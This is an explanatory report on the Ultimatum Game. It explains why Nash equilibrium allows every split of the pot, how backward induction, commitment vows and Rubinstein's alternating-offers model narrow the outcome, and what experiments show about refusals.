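# The Ultimatum Game's many equilibria and why game theory alone does not pick a split

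## The rules of the game and the terms used to analyse it

In the Ultimatum Game, two players have to divide a sum of money, the pot. One player, the proposer, names a division, and the other, the responder, accepts or refuses it. If the responder accepts, each player takes the share that the proposer named; if he refuses, neither gets anything. They play only once, with no counteroffers from the responder and no improved offer from the proposer after a refusal. Both players know these rules before they start. Economists use the game as a minimal model of bargaining. It also raises a problem for game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, because the theory's basic test for a stable outcome does not single out one way of dividing the pot.

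Unless stated otherwise, the pot is $10, and the players can divide it only in whole dollars, as in the version in *Game Theory Refresher* (Niederle, 2009). An "offer" is always the responder's share, so a proposer who offers $3 is trying to keep $7. There are eleven possible offers, from $0 to $10.

Theorists were writing about ultimatum games by 1961, but the game became famous through an experiment that Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze (1982) published as *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining*. Werner Güth began preparing it in September 1977, his first month as a professor in Cologne, after he received 1,000 German marks for experiments from a workshop for game theorists and social psychologists, as Güth and Kocher (2013) recall in *More than thirty years of ultimatum bargaining experiments*. The players were 42 economics students, who bargained over pots of 4 to 10 marks.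 Responders refused almost a fifth of the offers, according to Osborne (2004) in *Extensive Games with Perfect Information*.

### What the game stands for

Suppose a woman owns the only used car for sale in town, and it is worth $5,000 to her. The only person who wants to buy it values it at $8,000. Any price between $5,000 and $8,000 leaves both of them better off than no sale. The sale creates a gain of $3,000, and the price only determines how that gain is divided. At $5,001 the seller gains $1 and the buyer gains $2,999, while at $7,999 the seller gains $2,999 and the buyer gains $1.

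Suppose the buyer credibly insists that he will pay $5,300 and no more. The seller can either take $300 of the $3,000 gain or keep her car and gain nothing. Yudkowsky, who gives this example in *Ultimatum Game*, points out that she is in the same position as a responder offered $1 out of $10. Each extra dollar offered to the responder in the ten-dollar game corresponds to another $300 on the price of the car, so an even split of the gain means a price of $6,500.

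A car sale resembles the Ultimatum Game only in part. People who sell cars make several offers and counteroffers, and they may care what the next customer will hear about the deal. The example also assumes one seller and one buyer. If a second buyer were willing to pay $7,000, the first could hardly hold the price at $5,300, and the price would depend largely on competition instead of bargaining. For this reason, Yudkowsky thinks the game is an even better model of a union facing a company, where there is no common market with competing offers.

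### Payoffs and strategies

Game theorists describe what a player wants by assigning a number, called a payoff, to each way the game can end. Niederle warns that payoffs are strictly utilities, not sums of money. They represent how much the player prefers one ending to another, including how she feels about gambles between them. Dollars can stand in for utilities only if the player's preferences follow the dollars. The standard analysis of the Ultimatum Game assumes that they do, and that each player wants as much money as possible for herself and does not care what the other receives. This report makes the same assumption unless it states another. The assumption is substantial, and much of the argument about the game concerns it.

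A strategy is a plan for what a player will do at every point where it could be her turn. The proposer moves once, at the start, so her strategy is just an offer. The responder sees the offer before he answers, so, as Niederle explains, his strategy has to contain an answer to each of the eleven offers he might see, rather than a single "accept" or "refuse". "Accept $3 or more, refuse anything less" is a strategy. "Accept even amounts and refuse odd ones" is also a strategy, though a strange one. With two possible answers to each of eleven offers, the responder has 2<sup>11</sup> = 2,048 strategies, while the proposer has eleven. Most of the discussion concerns the few in which he accepts every offer at or above some amount, called his acceptance threshold.

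Each play of the game uses only one of the responder's eleven answers, the one to the offer he receives. But the proposer's best offer also depends on his other answers. Suppose she offers $5 and he accepts. If he would also have accepted $4, she could have kept another dollar, but if he would have refused it, offering $4 would have left her with nothing. So two responders can both accept $5, yet one gives her a reason to offer $5 and the other a reason to offer less. A record of the play therefore only partly explains why it happened, because it omits the responder's answers to offers he never received.

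Osborne describes two ways of understanding the idea, which differ in how the proposer comes to know those answers. In the first, people drawn from large populations play the game repeatedly, and occasionally someone makes a mistake or experiments. Offers of $4 therefore turn up occasionally, and proposers learn from experience how responders treat them. They don't need to know anything about the responders' preferences or ability to reason. In the second, the proposer has no experience of the game but knows what the responder wants and that he is rational, so she works out his answer to each offer by putting herself in his place. Osborne adds that this second interpretation fails when some player has two equally good actions at some point in the game. This happens in the Ultimatum Game, because a responder offered $0 gets nothing whether he accepts or refuses.

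A strategy is not binding, so a responder who plans to refuse $4 can still accept it when it is offered. A commitment is a binding choice of future behaviour that a player makes before the other side acts and that the other side can verify. The rules of the basic game provide no way to make one.

### Best replies and equilibria

A best reply is a strategy that earns a player at least as much as any other strategy would, given the other player's strategy. If the proposer offers $3, any responder strategy that includes accepting $3 is a best reply, whatever it prescribes for the other ten offers, so half of the responder's 2,048 strategies are best replies.

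A Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a pair of strategies that are best replies to each other, meaning that neither player can gain by changing only their own. "Offer $5" together with "accept everything" is not a Nash equilibrium, because the proposer could offer $4 instead and keep a dollar more. The fairness of the division plays no part in the definition.

Reinhard Selten, a German economist, introduced a stricter test in 1965, based on subgames. A subgame is whatever remains of a game after some sequence of moves. The ten-dollar game has twelve subgames: the whole game, and the responder's decision after each of the eleven offers. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a pair of strategies that form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those the players never reach. A responder who plans to refuse $2 fails this test even if the proposer always offers $5,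 because accepting a $2 offer would leave him two dollars better off than refusing it.

Every subgame-perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium, but a Nash equilibrium need not be subgame-perfect. Osborne proves that in a Nash equilibrium each player already chooses optimally at every point that play reaches. Selten's subgame perfection also requires optimal choices at the points that play does not reach. In the Ultimatum Game, those are the points where the responder would answer offers that the proposer does not make. Nash equilibrium allows the responder to plan to turn down money there, since a refusal he never carries out does not reduce his payoff, but subgame perfection does not allow such a plan.

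### Efficiency, disagreement and selection

The Pareto frontier is the set of outcomes from which no player can gain unless another loses. All eleven ways of sharing out the ten dollars lie on it, because any change that helps one player takes money from the other. A split of $9 for the proposer and $1 for the responder is therefore as efficient as $5 each. Refusal is the only outcome not on the frontier, since both players get nothing when both could have had something. For Güth and Kocher, the game is distinctive because the pot has a fixed size and the players can waste any of it only by failing to agree. A preference for efficiency is thus a reason to reach some agreement, but it does not help in choosing which one.

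The disagreement point is what each player gets if there is no deal, which in the ten-dollar game is zero for both. CORE Econ's *The ultimatum game*, part of an economics textbook, describes the same idea as each player's next best alternative, so the players compare any share of the pot with having no pot. In the car example, the seller keeps her car and the buyer keeps his money if there is no deal, so both gain nothing. The disagreement point need not be zero. If another buyer had made the seller a firm offer of $5,600, she could walk away from the first buyer and still gain $600, so the two of them would be bargaining over only the remaining $2,400.

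Equilibrium selection is the question of which equilibrium players will play, or ought to play, when a game has several. Suppose that two pairs of strategies in the ten-dollar game were both Nash equilibria, one ending in $5 each and the other in $8 for the proposer and $2 for the responder. The definition of Nash equilibrium would give no reason to expect one over the other. In some games, the players don't much care which equilibrium they reach. Drivers can all keep left or all keep right, for example, and hardly anyone minds which, as long as everyone does the same. But in the ten-dollar example, the proposer would be $3 better off with the $8 and $2 split, and the responder $3 better off with the equal split. A game with several efficient equilibria that the players rank differently is a bargaining problem.

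### Three separate questions

The "solution" of the Ultimatum Game can mean three things. It can mean the divisions of the pot that are possible in equilibrium, which follow by proof from the rules, the payoffs and a definition of equilibrium. It can mean what people do, which takes experiments to find out. Or it can mean what a rational agent should do, which neither proofs about equilibria nor experimental results settle by themselves. Writers on the game often shift between these meanings.

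A prediction about behaviour combines a definition of equilibrium with an assumption about payoffs, and the Cologne experiment tested the two together. The refusals there conflict with the prediction that a player who wants only money will not turn money down, but they do not show which of the two is wrong. Osborne notes that the students may have cared about how much the other player got, in which case some refusals were good replies. Güth and Kocher similarly argue that the experiments count against "material opportunism", the assumption that people maximise their own payoff in every situation, but not against rationality in a broader sense. *Does Economic Theory Fail?*, a chapter in a book on behavioural economics, narrows the failure further to subgame perfection with selfish players and holds that Nash equilibrium survives.

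Nash equilibrium is also an unreliable guide to what a player should do. Niederle observes that its definition in effect assumes that each player knows what the other will do. A proposer who knows the responder's strategy can work out her best reply, but if she doesn't know it, she learns very little from being told that a pair of strategies is an equilibrium. This is particularly true if there are other equilibria, because her strategy from one may do badly against the responder's strategy from another.

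Yudkowsky asks what the smallest offer is that a rational responder should accept. He also objects to the common inference that people must be irrational because they refuse $1. That inference needs the premise that a rational responder would take the dollar, which is already an answer to his question. Experiments cannot establish this premise, because whether it is true depends on what one thinks rational choice requires, and theories of rational choice disagree about that.

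Facts about behaviour can affect advice to a proposer. If she cares only about money and knows that many responders reject low offers, she has a reason to offer more than $1, whether or not those responders are being sensible.

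## One offer for ten dollars: why every split is an equilibrium

A proposer who knows her responder's acceptance threshold offers exactly that amount, because he would reject less and offering more would leave her with less money. The responder then cannot do better by changing his strategy. This reasoning holds for a threshold of $9 as well as $1, so every division of the pot is the outcome of some Nash equilibrium. In *A Little Behavioralism Can Go a Long Way*, Binmore and Swierzbinski (2006) state the result for "any split of the money whatsoever", assuming that the players want only income.

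### The proof

For a threshold of k dollars, the responder accepts every offer of at least k and refuses every smaller one, and the proposer offers exactly k. To check that these strategies form an equilibrium, we hold the responder's strategy fixed and consider every other offer the proposer could make. Then we hold her offer fixed and consider every other strategy he could use.

When k = 5, each player gets $5. The proposer gets nothing if she offers less than $5, because the responder refuses. If she offers more, he accepts, but she keeps at most $4. So all ten of her alternatives earn her less than $5. The responder has 2,047 alternatives, but because she offers $5, only his answer to that offer affects what he earns. Any strategy that accepts $5 earns him the same $5, and any that refuses it earns him nothing.

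With k = 1, the proposer keeps $9. She could get more only by offering $0, which the responder refuses. He gets just $1, but he cannot get more by changing his strategy while her offer stays at $1. If he raises his threshold to $5, he rejects the offer and gets nothing.

With k = 9, the proposer gets just $1. The responder refuses every offer below $9, and offering all $10 would leave her with nothing, so she can't do better than offering $9. He can only lose by refusing it. Yudkowsky describes a proposer in this position, who works out that the responder will reject anything less than $9 and gives in.

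The table shows what the proposer earns from each offer against these three thresholds. Her best offer is always the threshold itself.

| Offer | Threshold $1 | Threshold $5 | Threshold $9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $1 | **$9** | $0 | $0 |
| $2 | $8 | $0 | $0 |
| $3 | $7 | $0 | $0 |
| $4 | $6 | $0 | $0 |
| $5 | $5 | **$5** | $0 |
| $6 | $4 | $4 | $0 |
| $7 | $3 | $3 | $0 |
| $8 | $2 | $2 | $0 |
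| $9 | $1 | $1 | **$1** |
| $10 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

In general, if the responder accepts only offers of at least k, the proposer does best among accepted offers by offering exactly k, which leaves her 10 − k. A lower offer would be refused and earn her 0, and 10 − k is never negative, so she cannot gain by making one. The responder earns k if he accepts her offer and 0 if he refuses, so he cannot gain by refusing. Each strategy is therefore a best reply to the other for every k from 0 to 10.

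The two extreme cases are weaker than the rest. When k = 10, the proposer gets nothing whatever she offers, so she has no particular reason to offer $10. When k = 0, the responder gets nothing whether she accepts or rejects the offer of $0. Niederle checks both cases and counts them as equilibria, because Nash equilibrium requires only that neither player could do better by changing her own strategy.

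The argument does not depend on whole-dollar offers. In Osborne's version the proposer can offer any amount, even a fraction of a cent, and the same two checks work for every threshold between nothing and the whole pot, so there are infinitely many equilibrium splits.

### Which pairs of strategies are equilibria

Although every split is the outcome of some equilibrium, most pairs of strategies are not equilibria. If the proposer offers $6 to a responder whose threshold is $5, she could keep another dollar by offering $5, which he would still accept. If she offers $4, he refuses, and either player could gain by changing strategy alone. She could raise her offer to $5, or he could accept the $4.

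In the lecture slides *Ultimatum Bargaining*, Andreoni gives a general rule for constructing equilibria. The responder may choose any set of offers to accept, and the proposer then offers the smallest amount in that set. In Andreoni's example, the players divide 100 points and the responder accepts only an offer of exactly 50, refusing even higher offers. The proposer's best reply is to offer 50, so the two strategies form an equilibrium. Andreoni concedes that the responder's strategy may not be reasonable, but Nash's definition does not require it to be.

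This rule lets us count the equilibria of the ten-dollar game, leaving aside strategies that randomise. There are 11 × 2,048 = 22,528 pairs of strategies. All but one of the responder's 2,048 strategies accept at least one offer, and each of those 2,047 has one smallest acceptable offer, which gives 2,047 equilibria that end in a deal. Two more equilibria end without a deal. The total is 2,049, or about one pair in eleven.

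These equilibria are spread very unevenly over the splits. The smallest acceptable offer is $0 in 1,024 of the responder's strategies, $5 in 32 and $10 in only one. This does not mean that low offers are more likely. The 512 strategies whose smallest acceptable offer is $1 differ only in their answers to the nine higher offers, and a proposer who offers $1 never learns those answers.

The unevenness disappears if the responder can use only thresholds. Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995) analyse such a game in *Learning To Be Imperfect*, with a pot of 40 units and offers and thresholds from 1 to 40. A strategy pair is an equilibrium exactly when the offer equals the threshold, so 40 of the 1,600 pairs are equilibria, one for each possible offer. Only the equilibrium with an offer of 1 is subgame-perfect, but the paper's main result is that simulated learners can settle on others.

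### An equilibrium with no deal

Niederle also describes an equilibrium in which the proposer offers $0 and the responder refuses every offer. The proposer cannot gain by offering more, because the responder would refuse that too. The responder cannot gain by accepting, because the offer is $0. Both get nothing, although nine of the eleven possible splits would leave both better off. Reaching one of those splits would require both players to change their strategies.

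If the responder refuses every offer, the strategies are in equilibrium only when the proposer offers exactly $0. If the proposer offered $1, the responder could gain a dollar by accepting it. In the other equilibrium without a deal, the proposer also offers $0, but the responder would accept the whole $10 and nothing less.

These equilibria are fragile because the proposer would lose nothing by offering $1, and the responder would lose nothing by planning to accept it. Gale and colleagues' game has no equilibrium of this kind, since its proposers must offer at least 1 unit and its responders always accept an offer of 40. This small change in the rules removes the inefficient equilibria but leaves forty efficient ones. Under the ten-dollar game's rules, two players can be in a Nash equilibrium without dividing the money.

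### Opposed along the frontier, united against refusal

Every deal shares out the whole ten dollars, so one player can get more only if the other gets less. The players therefore rank any two deals in opposite orders, but both prefer any split that gives each of them at least $1 to no deal.

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) distinguishes two aspects of bargaining. In the "efficiency" aspect, the parties look for changes that benefit both. An employer might save money, for example, by giving a raise to workers who agree to take much of their wages in merchandise. In the "distributional" aspect, more for one party means less for the other, as when two trucks full of dynamite meet on a road wide enough for one and somebody has to back up. Players in the Ultimatum Game cannot make the pot larger, so once they have decided to reach some agreement, only the distributional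 question remains.

Schelling argues that the parties' preferences cannot determine which agreement they reach. Suppose both would accept any point within some range rather than have no agreement, and both know the limits of the range. Schelling writes that "there is no resting place" in this situation, because at any point they reach, at least one of them would have been willing to retreat further, and the other knows it.

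Schelling's argument seems to contradict the proof that every split is an equilibrium, but the two take different things as given. In the proof, the proposer takes the responder's threshold as fixed and asks whether another offer would pay her more. Schelling asks why she should believe that he will stick to his threshold. In his account, a person concedes because he thinks the other will not, and the other holds out because she expects him to concede, so each person's expectation depends on the other's and no split is secure. In both arguments, knowing the payoffs is not enough to work out the result. Schelling looks for the explanation in bargainers' tactics, above all in the ways they bind themselves.

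Opposed interests alone would not cause this difficulty. In a two-person zero-sum game, one player's gain always equals the other's loss, yet each player's expected payoff is the same in every equilibrium. Nash pointed this out in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (1950), and noted that it need not be true of other games.

Suppose Ann and Bob are playing a zero-sum game with two equilibria, and Ann gets *a* in the first and *b* in the second. Let Ann use her strategy from the first equilibrium while Bob uses his from the second, and call her payoff *m*. Ann's best reply to Bob's strategy would give her *b*, so *m* is at most *b*. Bob's best reply to Ann's strategy would hold her to *a*, and his losses are her gains, so *m* is at least *a*. Therefore *b* is at least *a*. Swapping the two equilibria shows in the same way that *a* is at least *b*, so the two are equal.

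In the ten-dollar game, the proposer gets $8 in the equilibrium k = 2 and $5 in the equilibrium k = 5. If she makes the offer from k = 2 while the responder uses the threshold from k = 5, she offers $2, he refuses, and both get nothing. Compared with the k = 2 equilibrium, he has lost $2 and she has lost $8. The argument fails at the step where Bob's losses become Ann's gains, because a refusal hurts both players.

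The problem of choosing a split therefore arises only when the players have both conflicting and common interests. Some people find this combination hard to see. In a preface to *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) recalls a scholar of nuclear strategy and alliance politics who knew that conflict and common interest could coexist but had assumed they were separable.

### Why efficiency does not single out a split

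All eleven deals are efficient, so we cannot use efficiency to choose among them. CORE Econ's *Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* describes even the outcome in which a self-interested responder accepts the smallest possible offer as efficient, though unfair.

Adding up the payoffs doesn't help either, because every deal comes to $10. The total benefit might still differ between splits if a dollar is worth more to a poor responder than to a rich proposer. But payoffs in Niederle's sense represent only how strongly each person prefers some outcomes to others, so comparing one person's benefit with another's requires information from outside the game.

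Requiring both players to end up better off than they would be without a deal rules out only the offers of $0 and $10. Mutual benefit can't narrow the remaining nine splits any further, because moving from one to another always takes at least a dollar from one player and gives it to the other.

Binmore and Swierzbinski think social norms select one of the equilibria. In their view, people who meet an unfamiliar game in a laboratory first follow whatever norm its description brings to mind, and such norms evolved to select equilibria in the repeated games of everyday life. A society's norm could make any efficient deal focal, meaning that people expect each other to choose it. Binmore and Swierzbinski imagine a society in which the proposer keeps only $7 out of $40 and offers $33, which is as much an equilibrium as any other split.

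Binmore and Swierzbinski use the multiplicity of equilibria to defend the assumption that experienced players maximise income. Critics have treated the popularity of equal offers in experiments as evidence against this assumption. Binmore and Swierzbinski say this would be a serious challenge if the only Nash equilibrium were the subgame-perfect one, in which the proposer takes almost everything. But the equal split is also a Nash equilibrium, so equal offers are compatible with players who want only money.

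This defence succeeds against the inference from equal offers alone. But if every split is compatible with income maximisation, then no observed split can count as evidence for income maximisation either, and only the norm predicts which split people will choose. The defence also doesn't explain refusals. In an equilibrium that ends in a deal, the responder accepts the offer, so nobody turns money down.

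### Two other standard games

The Prisoner's Dilemma poses a different problem. In Andreoni's version, each player can push 3 points to the other or pull 1 point for herself. If both push, they get 3 each, and if both pull, they get 1 each. If only one pulls, she gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Whatever the other player does, pulling earns a player one more point than pushing, so the only equilibrium is for both to pull, although they would both be better off pushing.

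Here equilibrium analysis gives a definite answer, but it is bad for both players. An enforceable contract would help, because both would rather sign an agreement to push than get 1 point each. A contract would help much less in the Ultimatum Game, because it would have to specify a split, and the proposer and responder would disagree about which one.

In a pure coordination game, such as choosing which side of the road to drive on, one player can settle the matter by naming an equilibrium, because the other has no reason to object. In the Ultimatum Game, if the proposer suggests the equilibrium with k = 1, the responder understands the suggestion but would rather play the one with k = 9.

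*The Ultimatum Game*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that people too often use the Prisoner's Dilemma when bargaining is the better model. The post reduces a $100 version of the game to two types of player. A hardliner insists on $99, while a compromiser will accept as little as $1. Two compromisers get $50 each, a hardliner who meets a compromiser gets $99 and leaves him $1, and two hardliners get nothing. Three of the four combinations share out the whole $100, so in terms of total surplus this game is easier than the Prisoner's Dilemma.

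But total surplus is the same in those three combinations, so by that standard a player should not mind whether he gets $99, $50 or $1. The reduced game's two equilibria each pair a hardliner with a compromiser, and each player wants the other to be the compromiser. The equal split is not an equilibrium, because either compromiser could gain $49 by becoming a hardliner. In the full game, the equal split is an equilibrium if the responder accepts $50 but refuses $49. The post's two types do not include such a responder. They also leave out the players in Niederle's no-deal equilibrium, so the reduced game has no equilibrium that wastes the money.

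### What it costs to pick different equilibria

So far we have assumed that the proposer and the responder play the same equilibrium. Suppose instead that each picks one of the ten equilibria from k = 1 to k = 10 at random, without knowing the other's choice. The proposer makes the offer from her equilibrium, and the responder uses the threshold from his. Each strategy would be a best reply if the other player had picked the same number.

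There are 100 equally likely combinations. The offer equals the threshold in 10 of them. By symmetry, it is lower than the threshold in 45, so the players fail to agree, and higher in the other 45, so they reach a deal but the proposer pays more than she had to.

On average, the players lose $4.50 of the $10, the proposer earns $1.65 and the responder earns $3.85. The responder does better because high offers are more likely to meet his threshold, which brings the average accepted offer to $7. If the players could use smaller units, they would fail to agree slightly more often. With n equally likely equilibria, the chance of failure is (n − 1)/2n, which is 48.75% for forty equilibria and approaches one half as n grows.

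The players might fail to agree more often if each favors the equilibria that suit them than if both choose at random from all of them. Suppose that the proposer picks at random only from the equilibria that give her at least half of the pot, k = 1 to 5, and the responder only from those that give him at least half and leave her something, k = 5 to 9. They agree only if both pick 5, so they fail 24 times in 25. Two drivers who choose sides of the road at random fail half the time, but they have no such reason to pick different sides.

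These figures are not predictions. In Cologne, responders refused almost a fifth of the offers, far fewer than 45%, so the students were probably not choosing at random. Proposers may have had some idea of what responders would accept, or responders may have been more willing to accept low offers than random thresholds would imply.

Even when the rules and payoffs stay the same, a proposer's belief about the responder's threshold, the lowest offer the responder will accept, can be enough to determine her offer. If she thinks every threshold from $1 to $10 is equally likely, she expects the responder to accept an offer of x with probability x/10, so her expected earnings are (10 − x) × x/10. Her best offer is $5, which earns her $2.50 on average. If she thinks the threshold is equally likely to be $1, $2 or $3, her best offer is $3, which she expects the responder to accept for certain, leaving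 her $7.

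## Who moves last and who can bind themselves: predictions from backward induction

The equilibrium in which the proposer offers $9 depends on the responder's plan to refuse $8. If she offered $8 anyway, he would be choosing between $8 and nothing, and a player who wants only money would take the $8. A proposer who understands this can ignore his plan, because he will not carry it out. This argument is the strongest reply to the claim that any split is possible. It uses backward induction, which means working out what the last player would do in every situation he could face, and then what the player before him would do, given those answers.

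### From the responder's answer back to the offer

The responder moves last in the ten-dollar game. Accepting pays him more than refusing for every offer from $1 to $10, so he accepts all ten. At $0 he gets nothing either way, so both answers are optimal. Only two of his 2,048 strategies are optimal after every offer: "accept everything" and "accept $1 or more".

If the responder accepts every offer, the proposer offers $0 and keeps $10. If he refuses only $0, that offer earns her nothing, so she offers $1 and keeps $9. These are the only two subgame-perfect equilibria among the game's 2,049 Nash equilibria. If he can randomise, she offers $0 when he accepts it with a probability above 90% and $1 when the probability is below 90%, so he still never gets more than $1.

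The $1 figure comes from the size of the smallest unit. Gale and colleagues note that if offers must be in whole cents, the responder never gets more than one cent. If the pot is perfectly divisible, backward induction predicts only an offer of $0. A responder who refused $0 would still accept any positive amount, so the proposer would have no best offer, because she could always offer half as much.

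Gale and colleagues point out that to reach this conclusion, the proposer only has to believe that the responder won't use a weakly dominated strategy. A strategy is weakly dominated if another strategy never does worse and sometimes does better. For example, "accept $5 or more" is weakly dominated by "accept $1 or more", because the two differ only after offers of $1 to $4, where accepting pays more.

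Gale and colleagues criticize the subgame-perfect prediction, but they concede that the case for it "seems ironclad" at first glance and that the best-known objection to backward induction does not apply here. In a longer game, backward induction can require a player to treat her opponent as perfectly rational even after he has made a move that a perfectly rational player would not have made. This cannot happen in the Ultimatum Game, because each player moves only once. When the proposer makes her offer, the responder hasn't done anything yet. When he answers, he only has to compare two sums of money, and her rationality doesn't affect which is larger.

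Their own doubt is about whether careful reasoning produces the behaviour we observe. They think trial and error usually does.

### What the prediction assumes

The argument assumes that the responder's payoff is the money he receives. Suppose he would pay up to $2.50 for the satisfaction of rejecting a low offer. He then refuses $2 and accepts $3, and a proposer who knows this offers $3. Backward induction still works but gives a different split.

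The proposer also has to know what the responder wants, while the responder can decide without knowing what she wants. Suppose she thinks he will refuse anything below $5 with probability q and will otherwise accept $1. Offering $1 earns her 9 × (1 − q) dollars on average, while offering $5 earns her $5 for certain, so she does better offering $5 if q is greater than 4/9. A responder who would accept $1 can therefore get $5 because she is unsure about him.

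The players also meet only once. Gale and colleagues observe that people outside the laboratory seldom bargain anonymously, so someone who refuses money today may be protecting a reputation for toughness. A shopper who turns down a store's price may expect to find a better one elsewhere, in which case refusing does not leave him with nothing. But a second meeting doesn't automatically help the responder. If the two players know they will meet exactly twice, the second meeting is an ordinary Ultimatum Game in which he gets at most $1, so he cannot gain by refusing $2 at the first. A reputation can be worth more than that only if the players expect many more meetings or the proposer is unsure what kind of person she is facing.

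Finally, the responder cannot commit. Changing this assumption reverses the prediction.

### A responder who makes a vow

In the LessWrong post *The Ultimatum Game*, the players divide $100 in whole dollars and can talk for ten minutes before the proposer makes her offer. Under the ordinary argument, the proposer gets $99. But suppose the responder first proves to her that he has signed a contract that will destroy $1,000 of his money if he accepts anything other than $99.

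If the proposer offers $50, accepting would leave the responder $950 worse off than refusing, so he refuses. He also refuses every other offer up to $98. The proposer therefore offers $99 and keeps $1, since any other offer would leave her with nothing. Backward induction still gives the answer, and the responder still does what pays him most when his turn comes, but the contract has changed which choice that is.

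We can treat the vow as an extra move at the beginning of the game. If the responder can bind himself to any threshold, he works out that the proposer will meet any threshold up to $99, and he chooses $99. The players, their preferences and the method of reasoning are the same as before, but the responder now gets nearly everything because he makes the first binding move. In the basic game the proposer makes that move, because the rules make her offer final.

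The contract helps the responder only if the penalty is large enough to stop him from giving in. A penalty of $99 would be enough, since the highest offer it has to deter is $98. With a penalty of only $30, however, he would accept $31, because he would still have $1 after paying. The proposer would therefore offer $31 and keep $69. He would do no better than without the contract, and she would have $30 less.

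She must also learn of the vow before she makes her offer. If she doesn't, she offers $1, he is bound to refuse it, and both get nothing. If he can cancel the contract, he will want to as soon as she offers $1, so she has no reason to believe his vow.

Usher (2008), in *Mysterious Bargaining*, connects such vows to the indeterminacy Schelling described. It is rational for either side to give in to a demand that the other has backed with an irreversible vow. The result therefore depends on who can make such a vow first, and if both make one at the same time, they may reach no deal.

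### A pot that shrinks after each refusal

The LessWrong post also considers a game in which the proposer can make a new offer after each refusal. The pot starts at $100 and shrinks by $2 with each refusal, so nothing is left after fifty refusals.

We solve this game by starting with the round when only $2 is left. The post assumes, in effect, that the responder refuses whenever he would do equally well by accepting, so he refuses $0 and the proposer offers $1. When the pot is $4, he knows that refusing would get him $1 in the next round, so he accepts nothing less than $2. The least he will accept rises by another dollar with each earlier round.

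| Pot | What the responder gets by refusing | Smallest offer he accepts | What the proposer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | $0 | $1 | $1 |
| $4 | $1 | $2 | $2 |
| $6 | $2 | $3 | $3 |
| $8 | $3 | $4 | $4 |
| $100 | $49 | $50 | $50 |

The proposer prefers an immediate deal in every round because waiting would cost her a dollar. She therefore offers $50 at the start, and the responder accepts.

This equal split depends on how the responder treats ties, which are offers worth the same to him as refusing. If he always accepts ties, he accepts $0 when the pot is $2. Refusing is then worth nothing to him when the pot is $4, so he accepts $0 there too, and so on back to the first round, where the proposer keeps all $100. If he instead refuses ties in some rounds, each of those rounds adds a dollar to his share, so every offer from $0 to $50 is part of some subgame-perfect equilibrium.

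The split also depends on the smallest unit of money and on how much the pot shrinks after each refusal. If the players can divide the pot into cents, the responder gains one cent per round by refusing ties, instead of one dollar. After fifty rounds he has 50 cents, and the proposer keeps $99.50. If we keep whole dollars but shrink the pot by $5 at a time, there are only twenty rounds and he gets $20. The 50:50 result appears because the loss from each refusal happens to be twice the smallest unit.

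The objection that Gale and colleagues set aside for the Ultimatum Game also applies here. By the time the pot is down to $2, the responder has refused 49 offers that he should have accepted according to backward induction. The proposer may reasonably wonder whether he will act as predicted in the fiftieth round, but the whole calculation starts from the assumption that she is confident he will.

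An equal split is better supported if the players take turns making offers. Suppose the pot starts at $100 and shrinks by $2 after each rejection, and each player accepts any offer that matches what they would get by rejecting it. The proposer makes the first offer, the responder the second, and so on. The responder makes the last offer and keeps the final $2. When the pot is $4, the proposer therefore has to offer him $2, and she keeps the other $2. When it is $6, he has to offer her $2, and he keeps $4. When it is $8, they get $4 each. Continuing this pattern back to the first offer gives them $50 each, whether offers are made in dollars or cents.

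Mao (2015), in *Subgame Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model with Deterministic Procedures*, credits Shaked and Sutton with a rule that explains the difference. If the players are equally patient, each player's share is the sum of the pieces that would disappear if the other refused that player's offers. Here there are fifty pieces of $2. If one player makes every offer, she gets all fifty, minus what the responder gains by refusing ties. If they take turns, each gets twenty-five.

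### Rubinstein's alternating offers

The calculation for the shrinking pot starts from the last round. The economist Ariel Rubinstein removed that round in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982). In his model, the players take turns making offers for as long as it takes to agree, and they can split the pot in any proportion. The later they get the money, the less it is worth to them.

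Ann and Bob are the players, and Ann makes the first offer. A dollar in the next round is worth d1 dollars now to Ann and d2 to Bob. Both numbers are below 1, and a higher number means a more patient player. Let x be the share Ann keeps when she makes the offer, and y the share Bob keeps when he makes it.

If Bob refuses Ann's offer, he can keep y in the next round, which is worth d2 × y to him now. Ann offers him exactly that, so x = 1 − d2 × y. In the same way, Bob offers Ann exactly what waiting would be worth to her, so y = 1 − d1 × x. Substituting the second equation into the first gives:

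x = (1 − d2) / (1 − d1 × d2)

For a pot of $10, the shares are:

| Ann's patience (d1) | Bob's patience (d2) | Ann gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | $5.26 | $4.74 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | $7.14 | $2.86 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | $3.57 | $6.43 |
| 0.9 | 0 | $10.00 | $0.00 |

When Ann and Bob are equally patient, making the first offer gives Ann a small advantage. The advantage shrinks as both become more patient, and at 0.99 each she gets $5.03. Differences in patience matter much more. A player with patience 0.9 facing one with 0.8 gets $7.14 by going first and still gets $6.43 by going second. In the last row, money in the next round is worth nothing to Bob, so he gains nothing by refusing Ann's first offer. The game then reduces to the Ultimatum Game, and Ann takes the whole pot.

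The two equations show that this split is an equilibrium, but not that it is the only one. In the previous section's equilibria, the responder holds out for a fixed share. Suppose that Ann and Bob, both with patience 0.9, always insist on $5 each. If Ann asks for $5.40 instead, Bob can take $4.60 now or wait a round for $5, which is worth $4.50 to him now. He takes the $4.60, so his plan to hold out for $5 is not credible. Similar small increases in one player's demand rule out every division except Rubinstein's.

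When Ann and Bob have the same patience d, a short argument shows that the player making an offer gets the same share in every subgame-perfect equilibrium. Let M be the most that player could get in any such equilibrium, and m the least. If Bob refuses Ann's offer, he makes the next one, so refusing is worth at least d × m and at most d × M to him. Ann therefore gets at most 1 − d × m and at least 1 − d × M, which means M − m is at most d × (M − m). Since d is less than 1, M and m must be equal.

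Rubinstein also considers players who lose a fixed sum each round instead of a fraction of the value. Even a tiny difference in these costs then determines who gets all or almost all of the pot. If a round costs Ann $1 and Bob $2, Ann gets the whole pot. Bob can't gain by refusing, because it would cost him $2 and Ann would give up at most $1 to avoid another round. If we swap the costs, Ann gets only $1.

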